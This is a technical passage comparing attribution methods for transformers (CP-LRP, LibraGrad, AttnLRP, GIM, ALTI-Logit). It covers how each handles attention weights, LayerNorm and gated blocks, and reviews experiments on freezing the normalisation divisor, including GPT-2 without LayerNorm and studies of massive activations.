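$$g(z) = z \cdot \left[\frac{g(z)}{z}\right]_{\text{detached}}.$$

Detaching the ratio of output to input, which treats it as a constant in the backward pass, changes the attributions for smooth activations such as GELU. GELU multiplies $z$ by the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. At $z = 1$ its output is 0.841 and its derivative is 1.083, so Gradient × Input assigns 1.083 to the input. At $z = -1$ the output is −0.159, but Gradient × Input assigns +0.083. With the ratio detached, the attributions equal the outputs, 0.841 and −0.159. Ali and colleagues used the ordinary derivative in these layers, and Arras and colleagues report that early implementations of CP-LRP applied LRP rules only inside the attention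 blocks.

For the toy head with $q = 1$, CP-LRP returns the earlier value-path scores of 0.881 for $x_1$, −0.119 for $x_2$ and 0 for $q$, which add up to the output of 0.762.

### LibraGrad

Mehri and colleagues arrive at almost the same cuts from a different starting point. They call a function FullGrad-complete if

$$f(x) = \frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\, x + \sum_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial b_i}\, b_i,$$

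where the $b_i$ are the network's bias terms. This is conservation with an explicit share for each bias. Linear layers and ReLU satisfy it, and so do sums and compositions of functions that satisfy it, which covers classical convolutional networks. Products and quotients do not. If two functions are complete, the attributions for their product add up to twice its value, and those for their quotient add up to zero.

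Mehri and colleagues then prove that a product becomes complete again if the backward pass multiplies its two gradient terms by any coefficients $a$ and $b$ with $a + b = 1$. This requires both factors to be complete. If only one of them is, the backward pass has to detach the other, which amounts to coefficients of 1 and 0. LibraGrad applies this as follows:

- In attention, it detaches the weights, because the softmax is not complete.
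- In LayerNorm, it detaches $\sigma$.
- In GELU and similar activations, it detaches the factor that multiplies $z$.
- In gated feed-forward blocks such as SwiGLU, which multiply the outputs of two parallel branches, it halves the gradient of each branch.

LibraGrad is a modified backward pass that Mehri and colleagues combine with many gradient-based attribution methods. In a model without gated blocks, LibraGrad combined with Gradient × Input matches CP-LRP with the activation ratio detached.

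Mehri and colleagues also give an intuitive reason for the cuts, which is that ordinary gradients overemphasise locally sensitive modules and assign "counterproductive negative signals" to denominators. But those negative signals are correct as derivatives. In the normalisation example with input $(2, 0, -2)$, the third feature got the right sign only because of the signal through $\sigma$.

### AttnLRP

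A method that sends no relevance to queries and keys cannot identify what made a head attend to one token rather than another. Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, raise this objection to CP-LRP and propose rules that carry relevance back to the attention scores.

At a product of $N$ factors, AttnLRP gives each factor $1/N$ of the relevance. Achtibat and colleagues derive this from the Shapley value with a baseline of zero. A product vanishes as soon as any factor is zero, so all factors have the same claim to it. In attention, half of the relevance of each term $a_{ij}v_j$ goes to the weight and half to the value. Relevance then passes from the weights to the scores by the rule

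$$R(s_{ij}) = s_{ij}\Big(R(a_{ij}) - a_{ij}\sum_m R(a_{im})\Big).$$

Each attention score is a sum of products of query and key components, so half of its relevance goes to the query and half to the key.

Arras and colleagues show how to get all of this from a modified gradient. For the equal split, the code replaces each product $z_a z_b$ by

$$\hat z = \tfrac12 z_a z_b + \big[\tfrac12 z_a z_b\big]_{\text{detached}}.$$

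The value is unchanged, but the gradient at $z_a$ is now $\tfrac12 z_b \delta$, so Gradient × Input gives $\tfrac12 z_a z_b \delta$, half of the product's relevance. The softmax needs no modification. Multiplying its ordinary gradient, $a_{ij}(g_{ij} - \bar g_i)$, by $s_{ij}$ and writing $R(a_{ij}) = a_{ij} g_{ij}$ gives exactly the rule above. For AttnLRP, this version ran about 1.5 to 2 times as fast as the original code. The software library LXT has since adopted it, as documented on its page *How does the Input\*Gradient Framework work?*

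The modified gradient also shows that AttnLRP keeps half of the value path in a head and a quarter each of the key and query paths. These factors multiply across layers. If one head copies a word's content to a second position and a later head copies it from there to the last position, that route has a quarter of the weight it has in CP-LRP. AttnLRP therefore gives relatively more weight to content that reaches the output in few steps, though a word can regain some of the lost weight through its keys and queries.

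In the toy head, the output's relevance of 0.762 first splits into 0.381 for the values and 0.381 for the weights. The values receive 0.440 for $x_1$ and −0.060 for $x_2$, and the weights receive the same two amounts. The softmax rule then gives

$$R(s_1) = 1 \times (0.440 - 0.881 \times 0.381) = 0.105, \qquad R(s_2) = -1 \times (-0.060 - 0.119 \times 0.381) = 0.105.$$

Half of each goes to the key and half to the query. The final attributions are $0.440 + 0.053 = 0.493$ for $x_1$, $-0.060 + 0.053 = -0.007$ for $x_2$, and 0.105 for $q$. They sum to 0.591, which is 0.171 less than the output.

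The softmax rule causes the whole shortfall, since it receives 0.381 and passes on only 0.210. In general, the attributions for a head add up to

$$\sum R = \tfrac12\, \lambda^\top o + \tfrac12\, \mathrm{Cov}_a(s, g),$$

so AttnLRP conserves the output only if the covariance happens to equal it. Achtibat and colleagues accept this. The softmax still outputs $1/N$ when all its $N$ inputs are zero, and they argue that this default behaves like a bias term, which may absorb relevance in any LRP method.

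That argument does not account for the missing 0.171. If both scores were zero, the toy head would average 1 and −1 and output 0, so its default contributes nothing. The rule's bias term comes from extending the softmax's tangent at the present scores back to zero, where it gives weights of 0.671 and 0.329 instead of the true ½ and ½. The bias therefore absorbs $\tfrac12(0.671 - 0.329) = 0.171$, all of which is linear approximation error. Achtibat and colleagues say that the bias term contains this error, but their formula doesn't separate it from the default. When one attention weight is close to 1, the softmax passes on almost no relevance, and half of the head's relevance disappears.

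Forcing the softmax to conserve relevance, as earlier versions of LRP did by passing each weight's relevance unchanged to its score, can produce very large relevances at the next step. Suppose a score of 0.001 is the sum of two products, 5 and −4.999, and has received a relevance of 0.1. The linear rule divides by the score and assigns 500 to one product and −499.9 to the other, which still add up to 0.1. Achtibat and colleagues saw this effect when they explained a language model's answer to a question about Mount Everest. The relevances lay between −4 and 4 with AttnLRP and CP-LRP, but reached $10^{15}$ in size with two rules that force conservation, whose heatmaps looked like random noise.

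AttnLRP, like CP-LRP, freezes $\sigma$ in normalisation layers. Achtibat and colleagues justify this with a Taylor expansion around the zero vector, where $\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}[x] + \epsilon}$ is constant to first order. For the softmax, they expand around the actual input. Doing the same for normalisation would also make sense, but the bias term would absorb nearly all the relevance, which is the collapse described earlier. The choice of reference point therefore depends partly on which one gives usable attributions.

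### GIM

Edin and colleagues designed GIM (Gradient Interaction Modifications) to estimate the effect of changing several interacting components together. Conservation plays no part in their argument. Like AttnLRP, GIM freezes $\sigma$ and halves the gradients of products, which it does in three places: between weights and values, between queries and keys, and between the two branches of a gated feed-forward block. It differs from AttnLRP in the softmax. The forward pass uses the normal attention weights, but the backward pass recomputes them at a temperature $T > 1$:

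$$a^{(T)}_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}/T}}{\sum_m e^{s_{im}/T}}, \qquad \frac{\partial f}{\partial s_{ij}} \;\to\; a^{(T)}_{ij}\Big(g_{ij} - \sum_m a^{(T)}_{im}\, g_{im}\Big),$$

leaving aside the constant factor $1/T$. In the self-repair example with weights 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01 and values 1, 1 and 0, the score gradient for the first token was 0.005. At $T = 2$ the weights become 0.467, 0.467 and 0.066, and the gradient rises to 0.031. Achtibat and colleagues had suggested a higher temperature for explaining a saturated softmax at a classifier's output. GIM applies the idea inside every head.

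The flatter weights increase the gradient by including tokens that received almost no attention from the head. This helps estimate what would have happened if the head had attended elsewhere, but it makes the attribution depend on values that contributed little to the actual output. Edin and colleagues say they developed the technique empirically, choosing what best approximated joint ablation while giving faithful explanations.

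They use a numerical example to explain why they halve the gradient. Suppose $X = 3$ supplies both a query, $4X = 12$, and a key, $5X = 15$, whose product is 180. Setting $X$ to zero reduces the product by 180, but Gradient × Input predicts a reduction of $3 \times (4 \cdot 15 + 12 \cdot 5) = 360$. Halving the gradient gives the correct value of 180.

Halving the gradient works in this example because $X$ goes all the way to zero and supplies both factors. If $X$ only falls from 3 to 2, the product falls by 100, while the full gradient predicts 120 and the halved one 60. In the toy head, the query and the keys come from different inputs, so setting $q$ to zero removes a whole score, but the halved gradient predicts the loss of only half. When a language model predicts the next word, the query comes from the last position and most keys come from earlier ones. Halving then underestimates the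 effect of the query or a key on the score, except where both carry information from the same word.

### ALTI-Logit

ALTI-Logit, which *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* introduced, works forwards. The last position's final vector is the sum of its embedding and the outputs of all the blocks, so the logit for a word $w$ splits into one contribution per block. With the attention weights and $\sigma$ fixed, each attention block's contribution splits further into one part for each source position. Let $u_w$ be the vector that turns the final state into the logit, $t$ the last position, and $h_j^{l-1}$ the vector at position $j$ entering layer $l$. Ignoring biases, position $j$ contributes

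$$\Delta_j^l = u_w^\top \sum_{\text{heads}} a_{tj}\, W_O W_V L\, h_j^{l-1},$$

where $L$ is the normalisation written as a matrix.

By the middle layers, however, the vector at position $j$ no longer represents only the word at position $j$. ALTI-Logit estimates the proportion $m_{js}^{l-1}$ of that vector that comes from input token $s$ by multiplying the mixing proportions of all lower layers. It then assigns $\sum_l \sum_j \Delta_j^l\, m_{js}^{l-1}$ to that token. In one example, two intermediate vectors contribute 10 and 4 to a logit, and the word "upon" makes up ½ of the first and ¼ of the second, so "upon" receives $10 \cdot \tfrac12 + 4 \cdot \tfrac14 = 6$.

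The proportions do not depend on which word the model is predicting. If "upon" made up half of a vector, but the part of the vector that raises this logit came from another word, "upon" would still get half of the credit. CP-LRP avoids this because it follows the direction that affects the output. ALTI-Logit also does not trace the contributions of feed-forward blocks back to the input, so, as Arras and colleagues point out, its token scores add up to the logit only when those contributions are included. They adapted the method to Llama models but not to BERT, whose post-norm layers would have required a substantial redesign.

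The table compares the methods, with the full gradient as a reference. The last column ignores bias terms.

| Method | Value path | Key and query paths | Standard-deviation path | Feed-forward block | Do token scores add up to the output? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × Input | full | full | full | ordinary derivative | no |
| CP-LRP | full | cut | cut | ordinary derivative at first, later the detached ratio | yes, with the detached ratio |
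| LibraGrad (with Gradient × Input) | full | cut | cut | detached ratio; gated branches halved | yes |
| AttnLRP | half | a quarter each | cut | detached ratio; gated branches halved | no, the softmax absorbs some |
| GIM | half | a quarter each, with flatter weights | cut | gated branches halved | no |
| ALTI-Logit | full, then shared out by mixing proportions | cut | cut | not traced to the input | only with feed-forward contributions added |

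### The argument from conservation

Ali and colleagues and Mehri and colleagues argue, roughly, that attributions should add up to the output. They defend their cuts on the grounds that the cut gradient's attributions do this, while the full gradient's do not.

The first premise holds for an analyst who wants to divide a logit into shares, but not for one who wants to predict the effects of removing inputs. In the toy head, those effects summed to 1.823 rather than 0.762.

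The conservation requirement also becomes empty if a bias term can absorb any amount of relevance. Achtibat and colleagues count relevance that goes to a bias as preserved, and they note that a Taylor expansion around the actual input amounts to Gradient × Input plus a bias term. The full gradient also conserves relevance by that standard. In the toy head, its attributions sum to 1.602, and a "bias" of −0.840 makes up the difference. The premise must therefore restrict what counts as a bias, for example to the constants that the network actually adds.

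With that restriction, the full gradient fails. Ali and colleagues compared the sum of the attributions with the output for many inputs to two trained models. For a graph transformer that classified handwritten digits, the sum and the output were almost anticorrelated under Gradient × Input. They conclude that Gradient × Input scores are hard to interpret as contributions to the output.

A wrong total is a minor problem by itself, because multiplying every score by the same number would correct it without changing their ranking or relative sizes. Uniform rescaling can't correct the over- and underrepresentation of individual heads. But calling a head overrepresented assumes a standard for its proper share. Conservation within each head is one such standard, and a test that sets inputs to zero would provide another.

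The cut gradient conserves the output, with some exceptions. In the same comparison, CP-LRP's sums followed the output much more closely, with small deviations that Ali and colleagues attribute to biases. Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) object in *Revisiting LRP* that existing LRP methods for transformers overlook the encoding of positions and therefore violate conservation. For example, some models add a position vector $p_i$ to each token's embedding $e_i$. The relevance at the input is then $g_i^\top(e_i + p_i)$, where $g_i$ is the gradient there, so multiplying the gradient by $e_i$ alone omits the position's share, $g_i^\top p_i$. Ali and colleagues used the sum of both vectors in their comparison, which preserves the total but attributes the position's share to the word.

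Even with all three premises granted, the conclusion doesn't follow, because other rules conserve the output as well. Mehri and colleagues' own theorem allows any coefficients that sum to 1, including 2 and −1. Three conserving rules give different answers for the toy head:

| Rule | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $q$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CP-LRP | 0.881 | −0.119 | 0 | 0.762 |
| Equal splits, relevance passed unchanged through the softmax | 0.661 | −0.089 | 0.190 | 0.762 |
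| Integrated Gradients from a zero baseline | 0.764 | −0.236 | 0.233 | 0.762 |

Conservation doesn't require cutting paths, since Integrated Gradients satisfies it without cutting any. It also isn't enough to establish which of these attributions is faithful to the model. The query's attribution ranges from 0 to 0.233 across the methods, although setting the query to zero would remove the entire output.

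A further difficulty is that a cut gradient is the true gradient of a different function, $\tilde f$, obtained by freezing all the network's attention weights, standard deviations and activation ratios at their values for an input $x_0$. Conservation holds so neatly because $\tilde f$ is linear apart from biases. At $x_0$, $\tilde f$ has the same value as the original network $f$ but generally a different slope, so it is not usually a first-order Taylor expansion of $f$, though Ali and colleagues' phrase "locally linear expansion" of the head might suggest one. For the toy head, $\tilde f = 0.881\,x_1 + 0.119\,x_2$, whose slope in $x_2$ has the opposite sign to that of the real output.

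An attribution from $\tilde f$ can still be useful, because it shows exactly how the contents that the heads copied, at the attention weights they used, add up to this particular output. Stronger claims require evidence about the real model's behaviour, such as deletion tests, and the conservation argument provides no such evidence.

### Implementation invariance

Sundararajan and colleagues require an attribution method to give the same attributions to any two networks that compute the same function. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) proves that AttnLRP's equal split violates this requirement, using the product $x_1 x_2 x_3$ with inputs 2, 3 and 4. If the code first multiplies $x_1$ by $x_2$, the output's relevance of 24 splits into 12 for $x_3$ and 12 for the intermediate product, which passes 6 each to $x_1$ and $x_2$. If the code first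 multiplies $x_2$ by $x_3$, $x_1$ gets 12 and the other two inputs get 6 each.

| Computation or method | $x_1 = 2$ | $x_2 = 3$ | $x_3 = 4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal splits, $(x_1 x_2)\,x_3$ | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Equal splits, $x_1\,(x_2 x_3)$ | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Equal split of a single three-way product | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Integrated Gradients from a zero baseline | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Leave-one-out (set to zero) | 24 | 24 | 24 |

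Linear attention, a simplified form of attention without the softmax, offers the same choice of brackets. With matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$ for the queries, keys and values of all tokens, it can compute either $(QK^\top)V$ or $Q(K^\top V)$. You et al. trained small networks of this kind on handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, reduced to 14 × 14 pixels. The two versions shared their weights, so they computed the same function, with 85 per cent accuracy. The researchers then correlated the attributions from one version with those from the other, and with the effect of setting each pixel to zero.

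| Method | Correlation between the two versions | Correlation with leave-one-out, for each version |
|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 0.79 | 0.07 and −0.07 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.00 | −0.37 and −0.37 |

AttnLRP's explanations thus changed noticeably with the order of multiplication, which should be irrelevant to why the network recognised a digit. But the invariant method did not agree with leave-one-out either, and You and colleagues conclude that invariance is necessary but not sufficient. The correlations with leave-one-out should be read with some caution, because the researchers scaled each map to sum to 1 before comparing them. If a map's scores have a negative total, this scaling flips all their signs and reverses the correlation, so the averages could combine agreement and disagreement.

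A defender of AttnLRP can reply that the rule by Achtibat and colleagues already covers products of any number of factors. Treating $x_1 x_2 x_3$ as one product gives 8 to each factor, whatever order the code uses, which matches Integrated Gradients. You and colleagues similarly suggest merging larger parts of an attention block before propagating relevance. Researchers already merge batch normalisation into the neighbouring layer in convolutional networks. The repair works only if someone recognises which operations belong together, and You and colleagues have not yet developed it for full attention blocks.

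Standard attention is also less exposed to this problem than linear attention, because the softmax comes between the two products and the code cannot regroup them without changing the function. You et al. acknowledge this and say only that standard attention may violate invariance for certain operations. Neither their proof nor the MNIST test shows that two practical implementations of a standard transformer would receive different AttnLRP explanations.

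In this example, CP-LRP gives the same attributions under either bracketing. If $x_3$ is treated as the value and the other two factors are detached, they are 0, 0 and 24. But they depend on which factor is labelled the value, and nothing in the function $x_1 x_2 x_3$ determines that. In a transformer the architecture fixes the labels, so the results are at least reproducible. One might also argue that an explanation should reflect how a network computes its output, and not just which function it computes. That argument is reasonable for distinguishing between copying content and choosing what to copy. It is much weaker for the order of two matrix multiplications, which a programmer may choose purely for speed.

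## Experiments on cutting the normalisation path

Experiments that change only how $\sigma$ is treated can help show whether a gradient with $\sigma$ frozen describes a model better than the ordinary gradient. In most of them, freezing $\sigma$ improves the ranking of inputs, but the size of the improvement depends heavily on what else the method does to the gradient.

### Cutting attention, normalisation or both

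In 2022, Ali and colleagues computed Gradient × Input for each of their models with no path cut, with the attention weights detached, with $\sigma$ detached, and with both detached (CP-LRP). Seven of their nine datasets contained text, such as film reviews, tweets and lines of dialogue. The other two contained graphs of handwritten digits (MNIST) and of molecules that may block a certain enzyme (BACE). The table gives scores from their activation test on words or graph nodes, where higher is better.

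| Detached | SST-2 | IMDB | BACE | Mean of nine datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.847 | 0.920 | 0.646 | 0.728 |
| Attention weights | 0.855 | 0.911 | 0.645 | 0.737 |
| $\sigma$ | 0.907 | 0.935 | 0.702 | 0.777 |
| Both | 0.908 | 0.939 | 0.707 | 0.783 |
| (Random ranking) | 0.664 | 0.673 | 0.624 | 0.535 |

Detaching $\sigma$ alone gave 89 per cent of the average gain from detaching both $\sigma$ and the attention weights. It raised the score on every dataset, whereas detaching only the attention weights lowered it slightly on IMDB and BACE and made no difference on MNIST. On BACE, the ordinary gradient was hardly better than a random ranking until $\sigma$ was detached.

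Detaching the attention weights matters more in the pruning test, where a smaller error is better. On SST-2, the error fell from 2.10 to 2.02 with the attention weights detached, to 1.78 with $\sigma$ detached and to 1.56 with both detached. Detaching the attention weights reduced the error by 0.22 when $\sigma$ was also detached, but by only 0.08 on its own. Detaching only the attention weights increased the error on three of the nine datasets, while detaching $\sigma$ reduced it on all nine.

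The experiments used small models. The graph transformers had two layers. The film-review classifiers used embeddings from pretrained BERT models and reached 81.3 per cent accuracy on SST-2 and 88.1 per cent on IMDB. The scores have no error estimates, so a difference like 0.907 against 0.908 is too small to interpret, but an improvement in all 18 comparisons is unlikely to be due to chance.

The conservation plots by Ali and colleagues cover only no cut and both cuts, so they do not show which cut restores conservation. Conservation may also have little to do with how well a method ranks the parts of an input. On MNIST, the sums from Gradient × Input ran almost opposite to the output, but the method still ranked the important parts of a digit near the top, with an activation score of 0.942 against 0.948 for CP-LRP.

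### Frozen σ as one part of GIM

Results are less uniform for larger language models. GIM freezes $\sigma$, halves the gradients of products and flattens the attention weights in the backward pass. Edin and colleagues removed these modifications one at a time, testing 30 pairs of five instruction-tuned models and six datasets. Their version of comprehensiveness replaces tokens one after another with the embedding of a whitespace token, starting with the highest-ranked. It averages the fall in the output over all the steps and divides by the original output. Their version of sufficiency starts with the lowest-ranked token instead, so lower scores are better. The table averages each model's scores over the six datasets.

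| Model | Comprehensiveness, full GIM | Comprehensiveness, $\sigma$ not frozen | Sufficiency, full GIM | Sufficiency, $\sigma$ not frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.13 | 0.45 |
| Llama-3.2 1B | 0.68 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.29 | 0.73 |
| Qwen-2.5 3B | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.40 | 0.47 |

On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles, unfreezing $\sigma$ lowered comprehensiveness from 0.69 to 0.36 for Llama-3.2 1B. Qwen-2.5 3B was a consistent exception. Its comprehensiveness rose from 0.61 to 0.67 on BoolQ and from 0.63 to 0.81 on the hate-speech dataset HateXplain. Across the six datasets, comprehensiveness rose on five and stayed the same on the other, but sufficiency got worse on five. For this model, leaving $\sigma$ unfrozen therefore works better for finding the tokens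 whose removal hurts most and worse for finding those that hardly matter. Edin and colleagues offer no explanation. Over all 30 pairs, unfreezing $\sigma$ lowered comprehensiveness in 22 and worsened sufficiency in 29.

An appendix also reports the results of adding each modification alone to the ordinary gradient. The next table shows comprehensiveness for both experiments, averaged over the 30 pairs.

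| Modification | Added alone to the ordinary gradient | Removed from full GIM |
|---|---|---|
| (No change) | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| Frozen $\sigma$ | 0.39 | 0.55 |
| Halved products | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| Flatter attention weights | 0.37 | 0.66 |

Freezing $\sigma$ adds 0.12 to comprehensiveness when the other two modifications are present and almost nothing without them. Used alone, it raised comprehensiveness in 16 pairs and lowered it in 13, and for Qwen-2.5 3B on HateXplain it cut the score from 0.53 to 0.18. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier experiment, in which freezing $\sigma$ alone produced most of the improvement.

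The feed-forward blocks may be responsible. The models in the GIM study have gated blocks, while BERT-style models do not. Without halving, relevance roughly doubles as it passes through a gated block. When $\sigma$ is attached, the doubling can't build up, because each normalisation brings the total relevance of the vector entering the block back to about zero. If $\sigma$ is frozen without halving, a route through ten gated blocks would receive about $2^{10}$, or roughly a thousand, times its proper weight. That would explain why freezing $\sigma$ helps only when combined with halving, but nobody seems to have tested it. GIM also halves relevance at two products inside attention, and the study does not separate their effect from that of the gates.

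Flattening the attention weights made the least difference. Edin and colleagues chose the temperature for this flattening using Gemma-2 2B on two of the six datasets, so even the small benefit for that model may be slightly overstated.

Tests of this kind may favour a frozen $\sigma$ because they remove tokens cumulatively, and Edin and colleagues freeze $\sigma$ to estimate the joint effect of many tokens. Ali and colleagues also add or remove words cumulatively in their tests. None of these results shows that freezing $\sigma$ would better predict the effect of removing a single word.

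Edin and colleagues also used GIM to find circuits, subsets of the connections between a model's components that are enough for a particular task. They tested it on a public benchmark that keeps a fraction $k$ of the connections, those ranked highest, and replaces the signals on all others with signals from a different input. If $m$ is the difference between the logits of the correct and an incorrect answer, the faithfulness of a circuit $C$ in a full network $N$ is

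$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $\varnothing$ stands for the network with every connection replaced. The benchmark's performance ratio is the area under $f$ as $k$ goes from 0 to 1, and its model distance is the area under $|1 - f|$, for which lower is better.

| Method | Performance ratio | Model distance |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.27 | 0.75 |
| Ordinary gradient | 0.93 | 0.08 |
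| Integrated Gradients, applied to the inputs | 1.56 | 0.07 |
| GIM | 2.13 | 0.07 |

GIM had the best performance ratio in 10 of 11 combinations of task and model. But a circuit that behaves exactly like the full model has $f = 1$, so a ratio of 2.13 means that GIM's circuits favoured the correct answer far more strongly than the full model did, because they left out the parts that work against it. On the distance measure, which is based on how closely a circuit matches the full model's behaviour, GIM was barely ahead of the ordinary gradient. Edin and colleagues object that this measure ranks connections by absolute score, and so penalises a method for correctly finding a strong negative connection and including it early. The objection is fair, but the performance ratio still doesn't measure how closely a circuit resembles the model. They ran the removal experiment only on input tokens,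 so it is unknown how much freezing $\sigma$ contributed to the circuit results.

### Vision transformers

Mehri and colleagues tested LibraGrad on image classifiers. Their main test deletes image patches and measures how much accuracy suffers, so a higher score is better. For ViT-B, a standard vision transformer, they averaged scores over four datasets with 1,000 images each. LibraGrad raised the average for Gradient × Input only from 37.0 to 38.1, and on one of the datasets, a set of X-rays, it lowered the score from 25.5 to 21.6. It raised the average much more, from 48.1 to 62.8, for FullGrad+, a method that adds up the Gradient × Input scores of the vectors entering every layer and the shares of the bias terms. On seven other models, tested on ImageNet, Gradient × Input improved from 30.7 to 45.1 and FullGrad+ from 40.6 to 64.2.

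LibraGrad changes four things at once, so these gains do not isolate the effect of $\sigma$. Mehri and colleagues ablated the changes for one model, EVA2-S, using FullGrad+. Four of their results form the same two-by-two design as the text experiment, except that the activation functions and gated blocks keep LibraGrad's treatment throughout. The segmentation score measures how well the heatmap matches the outline of the object in the picture.

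| $\sigma$ | Attention weights | Deletion score | Segmentation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| attached | attached | 61.2 | 66.2 |
| attached | detached | 49.9 | 72.1 |
| detached | attached | 65.2 | 72.2 |
| detached | detached | 71.7 | 79.4 |

Mehri and colleagues call LayerNorm the most significant factor, which is true if one starts from the complete method. Reattaching $\sigma$ then lowers the deletion score by 21.8 points, close to the unmodified gradient's 48.0. But if one starts with both paths attached, freezing $\sigma$ adds only 4.0 points. The effect is larger in the complete method because detaching the attention weights lowers the deletion score from 61.2 to 49.9 while $\sigma$ is attached, but raises it once $\sigma$ is frozen.

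The cause of this interaction is unclear, and it does not appear in the segmentation scores, where each cut adds 6 to 7 points whether or not the other is in place. A heatmap can evidently follow an object's outline more closely while ranking the patches less well by their effect on the classifier. The comparison covers only one model and one attribution method, so the interaction could also be peculiar to EVA2-S.

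Of the other changes, halving the gated branches improved the deletion test result by 4.7 points. Detaching the activation ratios improved it by 0.1 points, and Mehri and colleagues suggest that the activation functions mostly operate where they are saturated.

To check conservation, they computed the absolute difference between the output and the sum of the attributions for 100 images. Averaged over seven models, it was 8.3 for Gradient × Input and 216.1 for CP-LRP, with 1,233 for CP-LRP on EVA2-S alone. LibraGrad combined with FullGrad, which also counts the share of every bias term, had an error of 0.0 in all seven. The amounts missing from CP-LRP are therefore probably the shares of the biases, which Ali and colleagues had blamed for only mild deviations in their own, smaller models. A method described as conserving the output "apart from bias terms" can thus leave a remainder much larger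 than the output. Yet for EVA2-S, leaving the biases' shares out of FullGrad+ reduced the deletion score by just 0.2 points, so again, whether the attributions summed to the output had little bearing on how well they ranked the inputs.

### GPT-2 without LayerNorm

*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* tests whether GPT-2 itself depends on $\sigma$, which differs from token to token, by replacing it in each normalisation layer with a constant close to its average. Replacing it in all layers at once damaged the model beyond repair, so the researchers replaced it one layer at a time and fine-tuned the model after each replacement, with an extra penalty on differences in $\sigma$ between tokens.

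This worked for all four sizes of GPT-2, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. On a filtered collection of web text, books and code, the retrained models' prediction loss was 0.03 to 0.10 higher than the original models'. Training for longer did not close the gap. On the unfiltered collection, the largest model did about as well as the original on nearly every text, but failed so badly on a handful that its average loss was 130, compared with 2.4 for the original. These results suggest that GPT-2 as originally trained depends on the variation in $\sigma$, but can mostly do without it after slight retraining.

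The same work measures the error from freezing $\sigma$ when a single component is removed. For every attention head in GPT-2 Small, the researchers compared the head's direct effect, calculated with $\sigma$ held at its current value, with the actual change in the correct logit after subtracting the head's output and recomputing the final normalisation. On average, the two differed by 49 per cent of the size of the actual change (95 per cent confidence interval 30 to 66). The figure was 58 per cent in a control model with the same amount of fine-tuning but its LayerNorm intact, and zero in the model without LayerNorm, as it must be when the last step is linear. Freezing $\sigma$ may therefore improve a ranking of tokens under cumulative deletion but still poorly predict the effect of removing one head, even when only a single normalisation lies between the head's output and the logit.

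Removing LayerNorm did not, however, make gradients better at predicting large changes. The researchers replaced the whole vector at a position with the one from a related prompt, before each block of GPT-2 Small, and compared the true effect with the estimate from attribution patching. They used 480 prompts in which the model has to work out which of two people receives an object. The estimates were about as inaccurate without LayerNorm as with it, with an average improvement across layers of −0.026 and a standard deviation of 0.082. This suggests that the other nonlinearities are enough to make attribution patching fail on whole vectors, as Nanda observed, even without normalisation. But the result comes from one task and one small model, and the other nonlinearities may have taken over some of the role of $\sigma$ during fine-tuning.

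The last feed-forward block of GPT-2 Medium contains "confidence neurons", which affect the prediction through the standard deviation $\sigma$. They write large vectors into the final state but directly move all the logits by about the same amount, and an equal shift of all logits leaves the probabilities unchanged. However, a longer final vector also means a larger divisor $\sigma$, which shrinks the gaps between the logits and makes the prediction less confident. When the researchers replaced the activation of each of three such neurons with its average, the loss rose in the original model but did not change in the model without LayerNorm.

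That model was also overconfident. The entropy of its predictions, a measure of how widely they spread probability, had dropped from 2.86 to 2.53, though the researchers doubt that the disabled neurons account for all of the drop. An attribution that starts from the gap between two logits and freezes $\sigma$ will give a confidence neuron a score near zero. That score correctly reflects how little the neuron affects which of the two words the model prefers, but it misses the neuron's effect on how confident the model is.

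Removing LayerNorm also changed the model's internals. In the original GPT-2 Medium, the first token's vector grows to a length of about 3,600, close to ten times that of other tokens. Without LayerNorm, it stays between 300 and 500. The share of heads that give the first token at least 30 per cent of their attention fell from 55 to 45 per cent. Attributions are easier to interpret in a model without LayerNorm, but they describe that model rather than the original.

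### Deleting activations while the divisor stays fixed

The long first-token vectors usually get their length from a few enormous entries, called massive activations. Setting these entries to zero directly tests what the divisor does when part of a vector is removed. In a vector with one entry of 100 and 99 entries of 1, the root mean square is 10.05, so RMSNorm turns each small entry into 0.0995. If the large entry is set to zero, the root mean square drops to 0.995 and each small entry becomes 1.005, about ten times its previous value. Any failure that follows could come from the missing entry or from the growth of all the others.

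Su, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models*, separated the two causes. Their models alternate ordinary attention layers with linear ones, which compress the preceding text into a fixed-size memory. At the input of every ordinary attention layer, they set the four largest entries of the first token's vector to zero. They then either let the divisor $r$ shrink as normal or kept it at its value before the zeroing. The table shows average accuracy on four tasks that require finding a fact in a text or recalling an answer.

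| Model | No deletion | Deletion, $r$ recomputed | Deletion, $r$ frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 340 million parameters | 28.9% | 4.5% | 15.2% |
| 1.3 billion parameters | 47.1% | 28.9% | 22.3% |

Deleting four randomly chosen other entries left both models at their normal level, so the damage comes from these particular entries. In the smaller model, freezing the divisor $r$ undoes 44 per cent of the damage. On one task, which asks for facts from web pages, it undoes almost all of it. Deleting the entries lowers accuracy on that task from 30.5 to 2.3 per cent when $r$ adjusts, but only to 29.7 per cent when $r$ is frozen. In the larger model, the shrinking of $r$ reduces the damage. Accuracy on the same task drops from 53.1 to 41.4 per cent when $r$ adjusts, and to 19.5 per cent when it is frozen.

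Even within the larger model, the direction of the effect varies by task. On a set of general-knowledge questions, freezing $r$ raised the score from 11.7 to 21.1 per cent, compared with 26.6 per cent without any deletion. The results for single tasks are rough, because each model was tested on 512 inputs and this comparison has no error estimates. The averages do show, as Su and colleagues conclude, that rescaling does not explain all the damage, because both models stay well below normal with $r$ frozen.

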